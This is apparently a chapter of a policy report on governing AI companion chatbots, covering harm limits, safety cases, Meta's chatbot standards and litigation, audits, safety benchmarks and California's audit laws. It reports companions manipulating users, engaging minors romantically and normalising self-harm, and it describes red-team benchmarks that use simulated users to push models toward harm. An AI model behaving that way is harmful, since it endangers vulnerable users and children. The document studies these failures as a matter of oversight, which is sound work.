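The policy starts with the harms a prudent person would expect, such as dependence, lost sleep, isolation, sexual content a user has refused, and encouragement of self-harm or delusion. The list has to include misuse. When New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, the company stressed how often teenagers get around its age checks, yet it claimed to be surprised that they misused its chatbots. Judge Bryan Biedscheid called such misuse "reasonably expected" in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

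Each harm on the list then needs a numerical limit. An internal Meta presentation from August 2022 estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. But staff can measure a harm for years without changing the product if no rule sets the level at which a release must stop. Biedscheid ordered limits that anyone can check. For example, Meta must not send most push notifications to minors between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and a person must review each report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. A precise limit can still be too loose. Biedscheid also capped minors' use of Facebook and Instagram at 90 hours a month. The 80 minutes of daily use that Character.AI's chief executive reported comes to about 40 hours a month, so a companion firm that copied the cap would restrict only its heaviest users.

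For each limit, the firm should fix the test, its sample size and the result that counts as failure before anyone sees the data. It also has to decide how to handle unclear results, which will be common at a small firm. An unclear result should block a feature that makes money and might hurt people, but not a safety measure such as a break reminder.

One named person should have the power to stop a launch, and staff need to know who that person is. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite testers' doubts. If the board can overrule that person, it should have to give its reasons in writing, because directors who have to sign such a document will think about how it would read in court.

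Users, staff and outsiders need a way to report harm, and a person should read each report by a set deadline. A large number of reports doesn't show that the system works. A commander in New Mexico's internet-crimes unit testified that most of Meta's child-exploitation reports were "junk tips". His team needed a warrant to open about three-quarters of them because nobody at Meta had looked at them. A companion firm should also log near misses, such as a threatening message that its filter caught, since it will have far more of those to learn from than deaths.

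A firm under pressure may find it easier to amend its policy than to break it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy for its models' most dangerous capabilities, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was candid about competition, but such a clause can let the least careful firm in an industry loosen everyone's rules. A companion firm could let managers tighten a limit at once but require a board vote and 60 days' public notice to loosen one. It should also forbid any loosening while a feature that fails the existing limit is waiting for release.

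Publishing a safety policy gives outsiders something to enforce, because a firm that misleads customers about safety can break consumer-protection law. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all. But lawyers will then prefer promises too vague to break, so a firm should publish its limits and results as well as its principles. Meta published enforcement reports, but the court found them inadequate, and an expert witness explained that they reflected what Meta's systems could detect rather than how often teenagers encountered harm. Internal rulebooks are also worth reading, and the programmer Willison (2025) calls them some of the best documentation of how AI systems should behave. A firm can still withhold details that would help people evade its detectors.

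### Hazard analysis for unprompted messages

A list of general harms is too coarse for judging one feature. Chemical engineers have a method for this called a hazard and operability study. A team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if each step went wrong in some standard way, such as too much, too little, too early or not at all. Applied to messages that a companion sends first, it might produce this:

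| What goes wrong | Possible harm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Too many | The user checks the phone all day | One a day at most |
| Wrong time | The message arrives during a funeral | A pause button on the notification |
| Wrong content | Guilt, longing or a curiosity hook | A second model checks every message |
| Wrong reader | A violent partner sees it on a locked phone | The notification hides the text and the character's name |
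| Wrong moment | A cheerful joke reaches someone who was suicidal last night | The crisis record switches the app to wording that clinicians wrote |
| None | Someone who relies on the message fears the companion has gone | Notice of outages |

The team then estimates how often each failure would happen and how bad it would be, and makes one person responsible for each control. Controls can also create new hazards. If the app stops sending messages after the user ignores three, someone who spends a week in hospital may come home and conclude that the companion has lost interest. The third message should say that the app won't send more until the user writes again.

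### A safety case for the same feature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The main benefit is that whoever wants to launch a feature has to show that it is safe enough. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold. Managers overruled them, and one of the engineers later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe.

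For unprompted messages, the main claim might be that they do not pressure adults into coming back, and that they raise the share of users who talk for over three hours a day by less than one percentage point. The argument would need at least five steps:

1. Only people who want the messages get them. The setting is off in every new account that testers open, and after a month at least 90% of a random sample say they would turn it on again.
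2. The messages do not use guilt, longing or hooks. Two people read 3,000 random messages and find no examples.
3. The messages do not make very heavy use much more common. The firm runs an eight-week trial among people who asked for the messages and agreed that half of them would have to wait.
4. Users at risk get different messages. Testers confirm this on accounts with a recent crisis.
5. The firm will notice if any of this changes. Staff repeat the second step every week, and one of them can turn the feature off for everybody within an hour.

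A reviewer should challenge each step. Finding no bad messages among 3,000 means only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If 200,000 users get one message a day, up to 200 of them could receive a manipulative one each day. A checking model that catches 95% of those would miss ten. Someone has to decide, based on their content, whether those ten are acceptable. Threats of self-harm by the character would be a reason to turn the feature off, but claims to have missed the user would only be a fault to fix.

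Even if the trial rules out a one-point rise overall, it provides little evidence about the loneliest users, who may be the most eager to turn the messages on. The firm would need a larger trial or a lower limit for them.

Safety cases can also become a formality. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave led a review of the aircraft's safety case. He found that it had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A companion firm with a million contented users could easily make the same assumption about its product. One remedy is to have somebody outside the product team write the strongest case against release, and to give it, along with the safety case, to the person who can stop the launch.

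### Meta's chatbot standards

A detailed written policy can also authorise harm. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example of an acceptable reply praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did prohibit chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

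The rulebook was specific and gave examples, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved it. But it marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate, and it said that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A contractor rating replies for training has no reason to mark down one that the rules call acceptable, so the model can learn to produce it.

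Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform that lets users post troubling material is different from one that produces it. A companion firm has to decide what its own product may say to a child, and that standard ought to be much higher than the one social media firms have long used to decide what to take down.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to share the revised version. Senator Hawley objected in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) that the company had retracted the rules only after they came to light. Senator Markey said in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* (2025) that Meta had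 disregarded the warning he gave two years earlier about chatbots and minors. Meta later blocked its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals. Perhaps the approvers never read that far into the 200 pages, or perhaps they read the examples and saw nothing wrong. Either way, more approvers would not have helped, and Meta needed one person whose job was to ask how each rule would affect a child.

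Some Meta staff raised safety concerns about its companions in early 2024. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that New Mexico's attorney general won a dispute at a November 2025 hearing over including chatbot records in his lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages that became public two months later. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic companions portrayed as under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but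 that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a "Mark decision".

None of the messages is by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and they don't show that he approved the passages about children. In one, an employee relays his view that the chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. A meeting summary records that he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking, but the messages suggest that the safety staff could argue but had no power to refuse. Meta released the companions in early 2024 and removed teenagers' access to them only in January 2026.

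In August 2026 Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised chats between its chatbots and minors in New Mexico. He also ordered it to stop adults there from simulating romance with a minor, which is close to what Sinha had advocated two and a half years earlier. The judge imposed $567 million on top of the jury's penalty, mostly for harms unrelated to chatbots. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, note that the order sets no deadline for the safeguards and that Meta plans to appeal.

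### Protecting the policy from revenue

Firms have several ways to give safety staff more power than Sinha had. They differ mainly in who can enforce them.

| Arrangement | What it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over launches | The release, until someone removes the veto | The board, or a court if a law or contract creates the veto |
| Pay not tied to engagement | What staff gain by breaking the policy | The board, through employment contracts |
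| Board safety committee | Managers, within the powers the board delegates | The full board, and in extreme cases shareholders |
| Advisory council | Nothing | Nobody, though members can resign or speak out |
| Whistleblower protection | How the firm treats staff who report | The employee and some regulators |
| Public benefit corporation | How directors weigh profit against the stated purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

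An internal veto lasts only as long as the holder's superiors accept it. In the European Union, a drug maker can't sell a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it, and the law doesn't let managers waive that requirement. Companion firms have no equivalent. They can come closer by giving the veto holder a fixed term, a direct line to the board and a large payment if the firm dismisses them after a veto. These protections wouldn't restrain someone who controls the board, as Zuckerberg does through his majority of Meta's votes, but a court order would. Meta has proposed a settlement with 51 attorneys general over compulsive use by children, according to the California Attorney General's Office. If a judge approves the settlement, it will become a judgment that Meta can't amend by itself.

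Pay incentives can undermine a good policy even while it remains in force. Wells Fargo's rules forbade staff to open accounts that customers hadn't asked for, but the bank set sales targets that many staff could meet only by doing so. It eventually found about 3.5 million accounts that staff might have opened without permission. A companion firm should not base bonuses on how long people use its product or whether they keep using it, but employees who own shares will still gain from growth. A product manager who owns 0.5% of a firm worth $200 million gains $100,000 if a feature raises the firm's value by 10%. The firm could hold back part of everyone's bonus for two years and cancel it for anyone who concealed a known harm. It should not cancel bonuses whenever harm occurs, because that would give staff a reason not to report it.

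A board committee has more authority because directors can order managers to stop. Delaware's courts also expect boards to make some effort to monitor the risks that matter most to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. A firm whose only product is a companion would struggle to argue that users' safety matters less to its business than food safety did to Blue Bell's. But shareholders rarely win such cases, and directors can meet the duty by sincerely attempting oversight, even if the attempt fails.

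Even a board with full legal control may give way under pressure. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after investors pressed for his return and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. When OpenAI restructured two years later, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt the release of a model. The agreement gives public officials some means of defending the committee, a protection the 2023 board lacked.

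OpenAI's other safety body has no such power. In October 2025 the company set up a council of researchers and clinicians to advise on healthy use, and stated in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Hours later Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. In January the council unanimously opposed the plan. Its members expected that erotica would encourage emotional dependence and that minors would gain access to it, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead. The company's age detection had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million of its roughly 100 million underage weekly users.

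OpenAI postponed the feature in early March 2026 and shelved it indefinitely later that month. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) attributes this to concerns among employees and investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also points to errors in age detection. So OpenAI kept the plan after the council voted against it and dropped it when people with more leverage objected. The vote may still have helped, because it became public before the final decision and investors could read about it. A firm that wants its council to matter should let members publish their advice and be required to answer it in writing before launch.

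Whistleblower protection makes a broken policy harder to hide, though it doesn't stop a launch either. In August 2026 a former insider told a federal jury that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. American law mostly protects people who report something illegal, and a companion that makes users dependent may be legal. California's 2025 statute on advanced AI also protects some staff who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so suicides that each followed a separate conversation would probably not qualify even if they totaled more than 50.

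A firm can fill the gap by promising in its contracts that staff may take safety concerns to regulators and, if the firm ignores them, to the press. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days of Vox reporting it.

Public benefit status gives users limited protection. In Delaware, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the business affects, and its stated purpose. This protects directors who turn down a profitable but harmful feature, which is valuable if investors are pressing them, but it doesn't oblige them to turn it down. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million of it in a listed company, can sue over how directors strike this balance, so a harmed user can't sue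 on that basis. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also end the status. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 but had given up the status by May 2024, according to CNBC. The next year it released Ani, a flirtatious companion. OpenAI's main business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, but that did not prevent the plan for erotica.

For a small firm, the best combination is probably someone with veto power who answers to the board, bonuses that aren't tied to engagement targets, and published limits. The first two put someone in a position to refuse, and the third makes that refusal harder to ignore.

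### Telling a binding policy from a statement of values

Biedscheid rejected some of New Mexico's requests as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". The same distinction is useful for judging a firm's promises, and the checklist below applies it to OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as a companion, but the rules cover romance and dependence.

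| Question | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|
| Do the rules forbid specific behaviour? | Yes. The chatbot must not engage in romantic talk or claim to have feelings. |
| Is there a number that counts as failure? | OpenAI does not seem to have published one. |
| Does a failed test stop a release? | OpenAI has promised to block releases over behaviour problems, without a public threshold for teenagers. |
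| Can a named person or body refuse? | Partly. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model. |
| Does loosening the rules take notice and reasons? | OpenAI publishes new versions of its behaviour rules but can change them when it likes. |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | Partly. They can test the product but not see the firm's error rates. |
| Can anyone outside make the firm pay for a breach? | Partly. Consumer-protection law covers misleading promises. |

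These rules are much more than a statement of values, and a parent can read them, unlike Meta's. But they are weakest on numbers, which makes every dispute about compliance hard to settle. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported that testers at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, concluded in October 2026 that the promised guardrails were not working. Without a published failure rate, OpenAI can treat any bad result as an exception, while its critics can take it as proof that the product is unsafe.

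OpenAI could begin with the age check. If it promised that no more than 5% of teenagers would end up in the adult version, a tester with 400 representative teenage volunteers could estimate the real figure to within about two percentage points.

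## Putting the product under independent review

In an independent review, people the firm does not control examine the product, and the firm can't suppress their findings. An outsider with enough teenage volunteers could check a promise about age detection without OpenAI's help, but most promises about a companion are harder to check because the evidence is on the firm's servers.

### What makes a reviewer independent

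Many firms can name an outsider who has looked at their product. Four questions help to show how much that is worth:

- Who chose the reviewer, and who pays?
- Can the reviewer see conversation logs and the results of the firm's experiments?
- Can the reviewer publish without the firm's permission?
- Can the reviewer delay a release?

There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for soot and dust, when 59% were. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and remeasured some plants to check the auditors' readings. Those auditors were 80% less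 likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants began to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change had the most effect.

Without logs, a reviewer sees only what any user sees. A reviewer also needs the firm's experiments to learn what managers knew when they chose a version. In April 2025, both the A/B results that favoured the GPT-4o update and the testers' doubts about it were internal to OpenAI.

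Outsiders can usually publish what they like, but they depend on the firm to leave their accounts open. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had given them. The power to delay a release is the rarest of the four, and without it reviewers may report their findings only after the feature is already earning money.

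| Form of review | Who chooses and pays | Logs and experiments | Freedom to publish | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics board | A university, or the firm if the board is commercial | Sees the plan of a study | Little | Can stop the study but not the product |
| Commissioned testing | The firm | If the firm agrees | If the contract allows it | If the contract allows it |
| Academic audit | Researchers and their funders | None | Full | None |
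| Advocacy group's rating | The group and its donors | None | Full | None |
| Certification | Usually the firm | What the standard requires | Often only the certificate | Can withhold the certificate |
| California's child safety audit | The firm, within legal limits | Necessary documents | The firm publishes a summary | Some riskier changes must wait for the audit |

A firm that wants a credible review has to give access to reviewers it can't stop from publishing. The reviewers with the most freedom to publish now have the least access, and those who do have access mostly depend on the firm.

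### Ethics boards and hired testers

At American universities, a research ethics board must approve most experiments on people before they start. A company testing its own product generally needs no such approval. A companion firm can therefore test a guilt-inducing goodbye on 100,000 customers without the approval a university researcher would need to test it on 1,000 paid volunteers. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether their moods would change. Cornell University's board decided it did not need to review its own researchers' part because Facebook had collected the data.

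A companion firm could pay a commercial board to review its riskier experiments. Commercial boards vary in quality. In 2009 investigators for the US Congress sent three of them a proposal to test a surgical gel that did not exist, and one approved it. Even a good board judges only whether an experiment treats its participants properly, and has no say over the product everyone else uses.

In commissioned testing, the firm pays specialists to attack the product or clinicians to grade its replies, and it can give them anything they need. But it also picks the questions and decides what to publish. To its credit, OpenAI admitted that the clinicians who judged its crisis replies often disagreed, but outsiders can't tell what it left out. A better contract would fix the fee in advance and let the testers publish after the firm has had 30 days to correct factual errors. It would also bar the firm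 from releasing the product until it had answered the testers in writing.

### Academic audits and benchmarks

De Freitas's team counted manipulative goodbyes on six apps without needing any firm's cooperation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) also examined Replika from outside, using simulated users with set personalities to raise risky subjects and labelling 1,674 of the resulting dialogues. Replika often mirrored or normalised what users disclosed about self-harm, restricting food, taking drugs or violent fantasies, when it should have redirected them.

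Other researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test situations with rules for scoring the replies. The first prominent one on companionship, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), is based on 53 Reddit posts about people's emotional ties to chatbots. It sorts the behaviour described in the posts into 31 kinds, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and tests each kind with prompts written by three AI models, 368 in all. A reply can reinforce companionship, maintain a boundary or do neither. When a user says the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them, Google's Gemma answers that this brightens its day, while Claude gently encourages the user to look after their human relationships too. All four models tested reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

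But a chatbot can reinforce companionship without doing harm. INTIMA counts follow-up questions as a way of retaining users, but questions also help people feel heard. A companion tuned to do well on the whole benchmark might resemble the formal assistant that did little for loneliness in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. INTIMA's scores for flattery and for encouraging isolation are more useful to a companion firm than the total score.

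The original evaluation also relied on one AI judge and one sample of each reply. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the measures with three judges, who all gave different labels in only about 1.6% of cases. Judges picking among the three labels at random would all differ 22% of the time, so the labels are not arbitrary, but the 1.6% figure doesn't show how often one judge disagreed with the other two.

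*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests conversations instead of single replies. It contains 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character suited to that user, and a scenario. One AI model plays the user and pushes for a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation, control or encouragement of self-harm. The model under test plays the companion and is not told what the test is about, and a third model judges the conversation. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over four conversation lengths, failure rates ranged from 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B, an openly available model.

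These tests evaluate models, but a companion app adds its own persona, memory and filters. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) therefore compared finished products under identical crisis conditions. The companion apps fell into the most harmful group, along with xAI's Grok 4.3, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did much less harm. So even a firm that builds its companion on a safe model has to test its own app, with the characters its users talk to, rather than rely on the model's score.

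### What a clean result proves

A reviewer who finds no failures still has to say how many there could be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Flourish, the well-being app in the farewell audit, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, but with a sample that size, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The last column shows how many manipulative replies such upper limits would allow in an app whose users say goodbye 100,000 times a day.

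| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Possible failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If one of the 30,000 conversations fails, the reviewer can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 6,300. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the reviewer would need about 47,000 conversations with only one failure.

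The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose 200 goodbyes come from ten characters, 20 from each. Replies from the same character tend to be alike. If their correlation is a moderate 0.2, the 200 tests provide about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate is about 7%. Tests of a platform with millions of characters therefore need to cover many of them.

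Reading 30,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. An AI judge can read them first, and if it wrongly flags 1%, people have only about 300 to check, which takes ten hours. The reviewers also need to know how many failures the judge misses. Reading 300 of the conversations it passed isn't enough, because even if they found no failures, up to 1% of the passed conversations could still contain one, a hundred times the rate they want to rule out. They should add a few hundred replies they know are bad and count how many the judge catches.

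### Common Sense Media's ratings

In April 2025 Common Sense Media, with help from Stanford psychiatrists, rated Character.AI, Replika and Nomi an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18, after testers posing as teenagers elicited sexual content and dangerous advice.

Its October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens was more systematic. The group's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, and it reran the same prompts, over 4,000 in total, on the same kinds of accounts when OpenAI launched the teen version. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but after the launch it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. The institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it and to keep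 teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. That objection is stronger against some findings than others. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent got an alert. By the rule above, the chance of an alert on such an account is probably below 25%. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI might have a good reason to wait for more evidence, since most alarms about rare dangers are false. But a parent would expect an alert when a child writes plainly about suicide on the first day, and OpenAI's objection doesn't make that expectation unreasonable.

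The age check raises a similar problem. It relies partly on when people use their accounts, so a tester working office hours may not look like a 13-year-old. However, test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

The missed referrals are harder for OpenAI to explain away, because they don't obviously depend on an account's history. Comparing results from before and after launch can't show that the teen version caused a change, since OpenAI may have altered ChatGPT in other ways during those weeks. Running adult accounts at the same time would help separate the teen version's effect from that of other changes. This limitation doesn't affect the main finding, which is about how the product behaved after launch.

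The institute's independence is strong on publishing but weak on access. It discloses that some of its money comes from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control. The harsh rating suggests that this funding did not make it lenient here. A campaigning group can also be biased toward harsh findings, because alarming results get attention. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by reporting how often an explicit mention of suicide led to an alert on real teenage accounts linked to a parent.

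### Certification and IEEE 7014

In certification, an assessor checks a firm against a written standard and issues a certificate if it complies. The closest standard for companions is IEEE 7014, published in 2024, which covers "emulated empathy" in systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions and other states of mind. Bakir and McStay list emulated empathy among the unresolved problems at Character.AI, along with the "dishonest anthropomorphism" of a character that seems more human than it is.

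IEEE 7014 sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using AI systems that emulate empathy. It covers how a firm should work, so a firm could follow it carefully and still ship a companion that tries to keep users from leaving. There seems to be no established certificate for companions based on it. IEEE has begun work on P7014.1, a recommended practice for general-purpose AI that acts as a partner, which would fit companions better. To be useful in a certificate, P7014.1 would need tests with maximum failure rates, such as no more than 1 manipulative response per 1,000 user goodbyes.

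A certificate also has little effect unless somebody demands it. Many American shops won't stock an electrical appliance that lacks a recognised safety mark, so makers that skip the test lose sales. App stores, insurers, or the care providers that buy companions for their residents could require a certificate in the same way. That would give an assessor some power to delay a release without a new law.

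### California's audit laws

California enacted three laws in September 2026 that address AI audits, but only one, SB 1119, requires an audit. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Most of the law concerns what chatbots may do with children.

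Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a firm that lets children use a companion chatbot must have an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before launch if the chatbot comes out later. It must repeat the audit every two years. An earlier version required annual audits, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

Until 2032, the audit rule exempts firms with revenue under $500 million in the previous year. That leaves out most firms that specialise in companions, including Character.AI, Replika and Chai, whose revenue is far lower. A firm that admits only adults doesn't need the audit, however much it earns. The rule will therefore apply mainly to large firms such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, if they let children use chatbots that count as companions. Many of their chatbots probably count, since California's definition covers systems that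 can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it creates a public register by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit an AI system's compliance with state law. They may not have interests that would impair their judgement, check their own earlier work, or use staff who held a relevant job at the client in the past year. Their reports must list anything they could not examine. The audited firm still chooses and pays the auditor.

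The rules on auditor independence have two gaps. A draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but the final text bars it only during the audit. The detailed independence rules may also come too late for the first audits. Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and the one that should apply now that AB 1405 has passed leaves those rules to AB 1405. They bind registered auditors, but the register need not open before the first audits are due. A firm audited in 2028 might therefore use an auditor bound by little more than the requirement to be an "independent third-party auditor".

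Of the four questions, Adam's Law handles delay best. If a firm's risk assessment shows that a substantial change would increase the danger to children, an audit must come before the change. But the firm makes that assessment, and nothing in the audit section requires the firm to pass the audit. Auditors are entitled to "all documentation reasonably necessary", which may or may not include conversation logs, and the firm can forbid them to copy or remove anything. The firm, not the auditor, writes the summaries for the Attorney General and the public. The Attorney General can demand the full report for cause, but it stays confidential.

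The third law, SB 813, lets the state recognise expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Hiring one is voluntary, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, whose bill it was. A firm might still hire one because an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if somebody sues over harm. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed late amendments that dropped a state safety commission and minimum standards. Xinhua reported that BSA still opposed both SB 813 and AB 1405, while OpenAI supported them. Without minimum standards, two auditors could use quite different tests to pass the same companion.

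### Harm that takes months

Some harm appears only as a conversation continues. The average failure rate across the ten models that Liao and colleagues tested rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven. In the seven-exchange conversations, 84% of failures began after the companion's first reply, and 16% of all failures began in its last two. MiniMax-M3, from the company that makes Talkie, had the second-lowest failure rate with one exchange (2.6%) but only the fifth-lowest with seven (18.5%). The rise may only reflect the extra chances to fail, but that hardly matters to a buyer comparing models.

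Seven exchanges still take only a few minutes. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew over four weeks of daily use. A simulated user doesn't become attached, lose sleep or stop seeing friends, and a judge might not mark any single reply from those weeks as a failure. If a companion says every night that it enjoyed the evening, each message is harmless, and the problem shows only in a user whose time with the companion has grown from 20 minutes a day to four hours.

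With logs, a reviewer can follow real users over time. For example, the reviewer can take everyone who joined in January, identify those whose use had increased by June, and read the companion's messages to them over that period.

A reviewer should take random samples of both conversations and users, because the two methods give different weight to heavy users. Suppose 5% of users have 40 conversations a week and the rest have two. About half of a random sample of conversations would then come from the heavy users, while a random sample of 100 users would include only about five of them.

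Logs can't show whether heavy use caused a user's problems or resulted from them, but the firm's own experiments can if it randomly gave a feature to some users and not others. A reviewer should be able to see every such experiment, including abandoned ones, and to ask for a new one. Logs also leave out life outside the app, so the reviewer should see any surveys the firm has done of current and former users.

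### How a review can go wrong

Auditors who depend on a client for future work have a reason to go easy on it. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The Gujarat experiment suggests a remedy that companion firms could adopt without waiting for a law. Several firms would pay into a common fund, and a body that none of them controls would assign reviewers at random for a fixed fee. A second team would repeat part of each review. Sharing the cost would also help small firms, which would otherwise pay more per user for the same review. A hypothetical $250,000 review would cost 12.5 cents per user for an app with two million users but $2.50 for one with 100,000.

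Firms can also tune a product to the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A companion firm could do something similar without meaning to cheat. Liao and colleagues trained a filter on the failures their own benchmark had revealed, and it detected harm much better than a general-purpose filter did. This is sensible, but a firm that trains on a public benchmark can no longer use its score there as evidence of safety. Reviewers should keep some tests secret, replace them regularly, and treat a much better score on the public tests as a warning that the product may be tuned to them. They should also use test accounts that are hard to distinguish from those of ordinary users.

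Giving reviewers access to chat logs creates a privacy problem, because users didn't expect strangers to read their conversations. Reviewers can work on the firm's premises, search the logs with software, and read only flagged conversations and a small random sample, with names removed. Someone who has described her job, her town and her divorce can still be identified without her name, so reviewers also need a strict duty of confidentiality towards users. The contract should keep that duty separate from any secrecy about the firm, or the firm will cite privacy to block embarrassing findings. Another option is to ask users to donate their chats. Donors won't be typical, but the firm can publish figures on the age and hours of use of its users overall so that others can see how donors differ.

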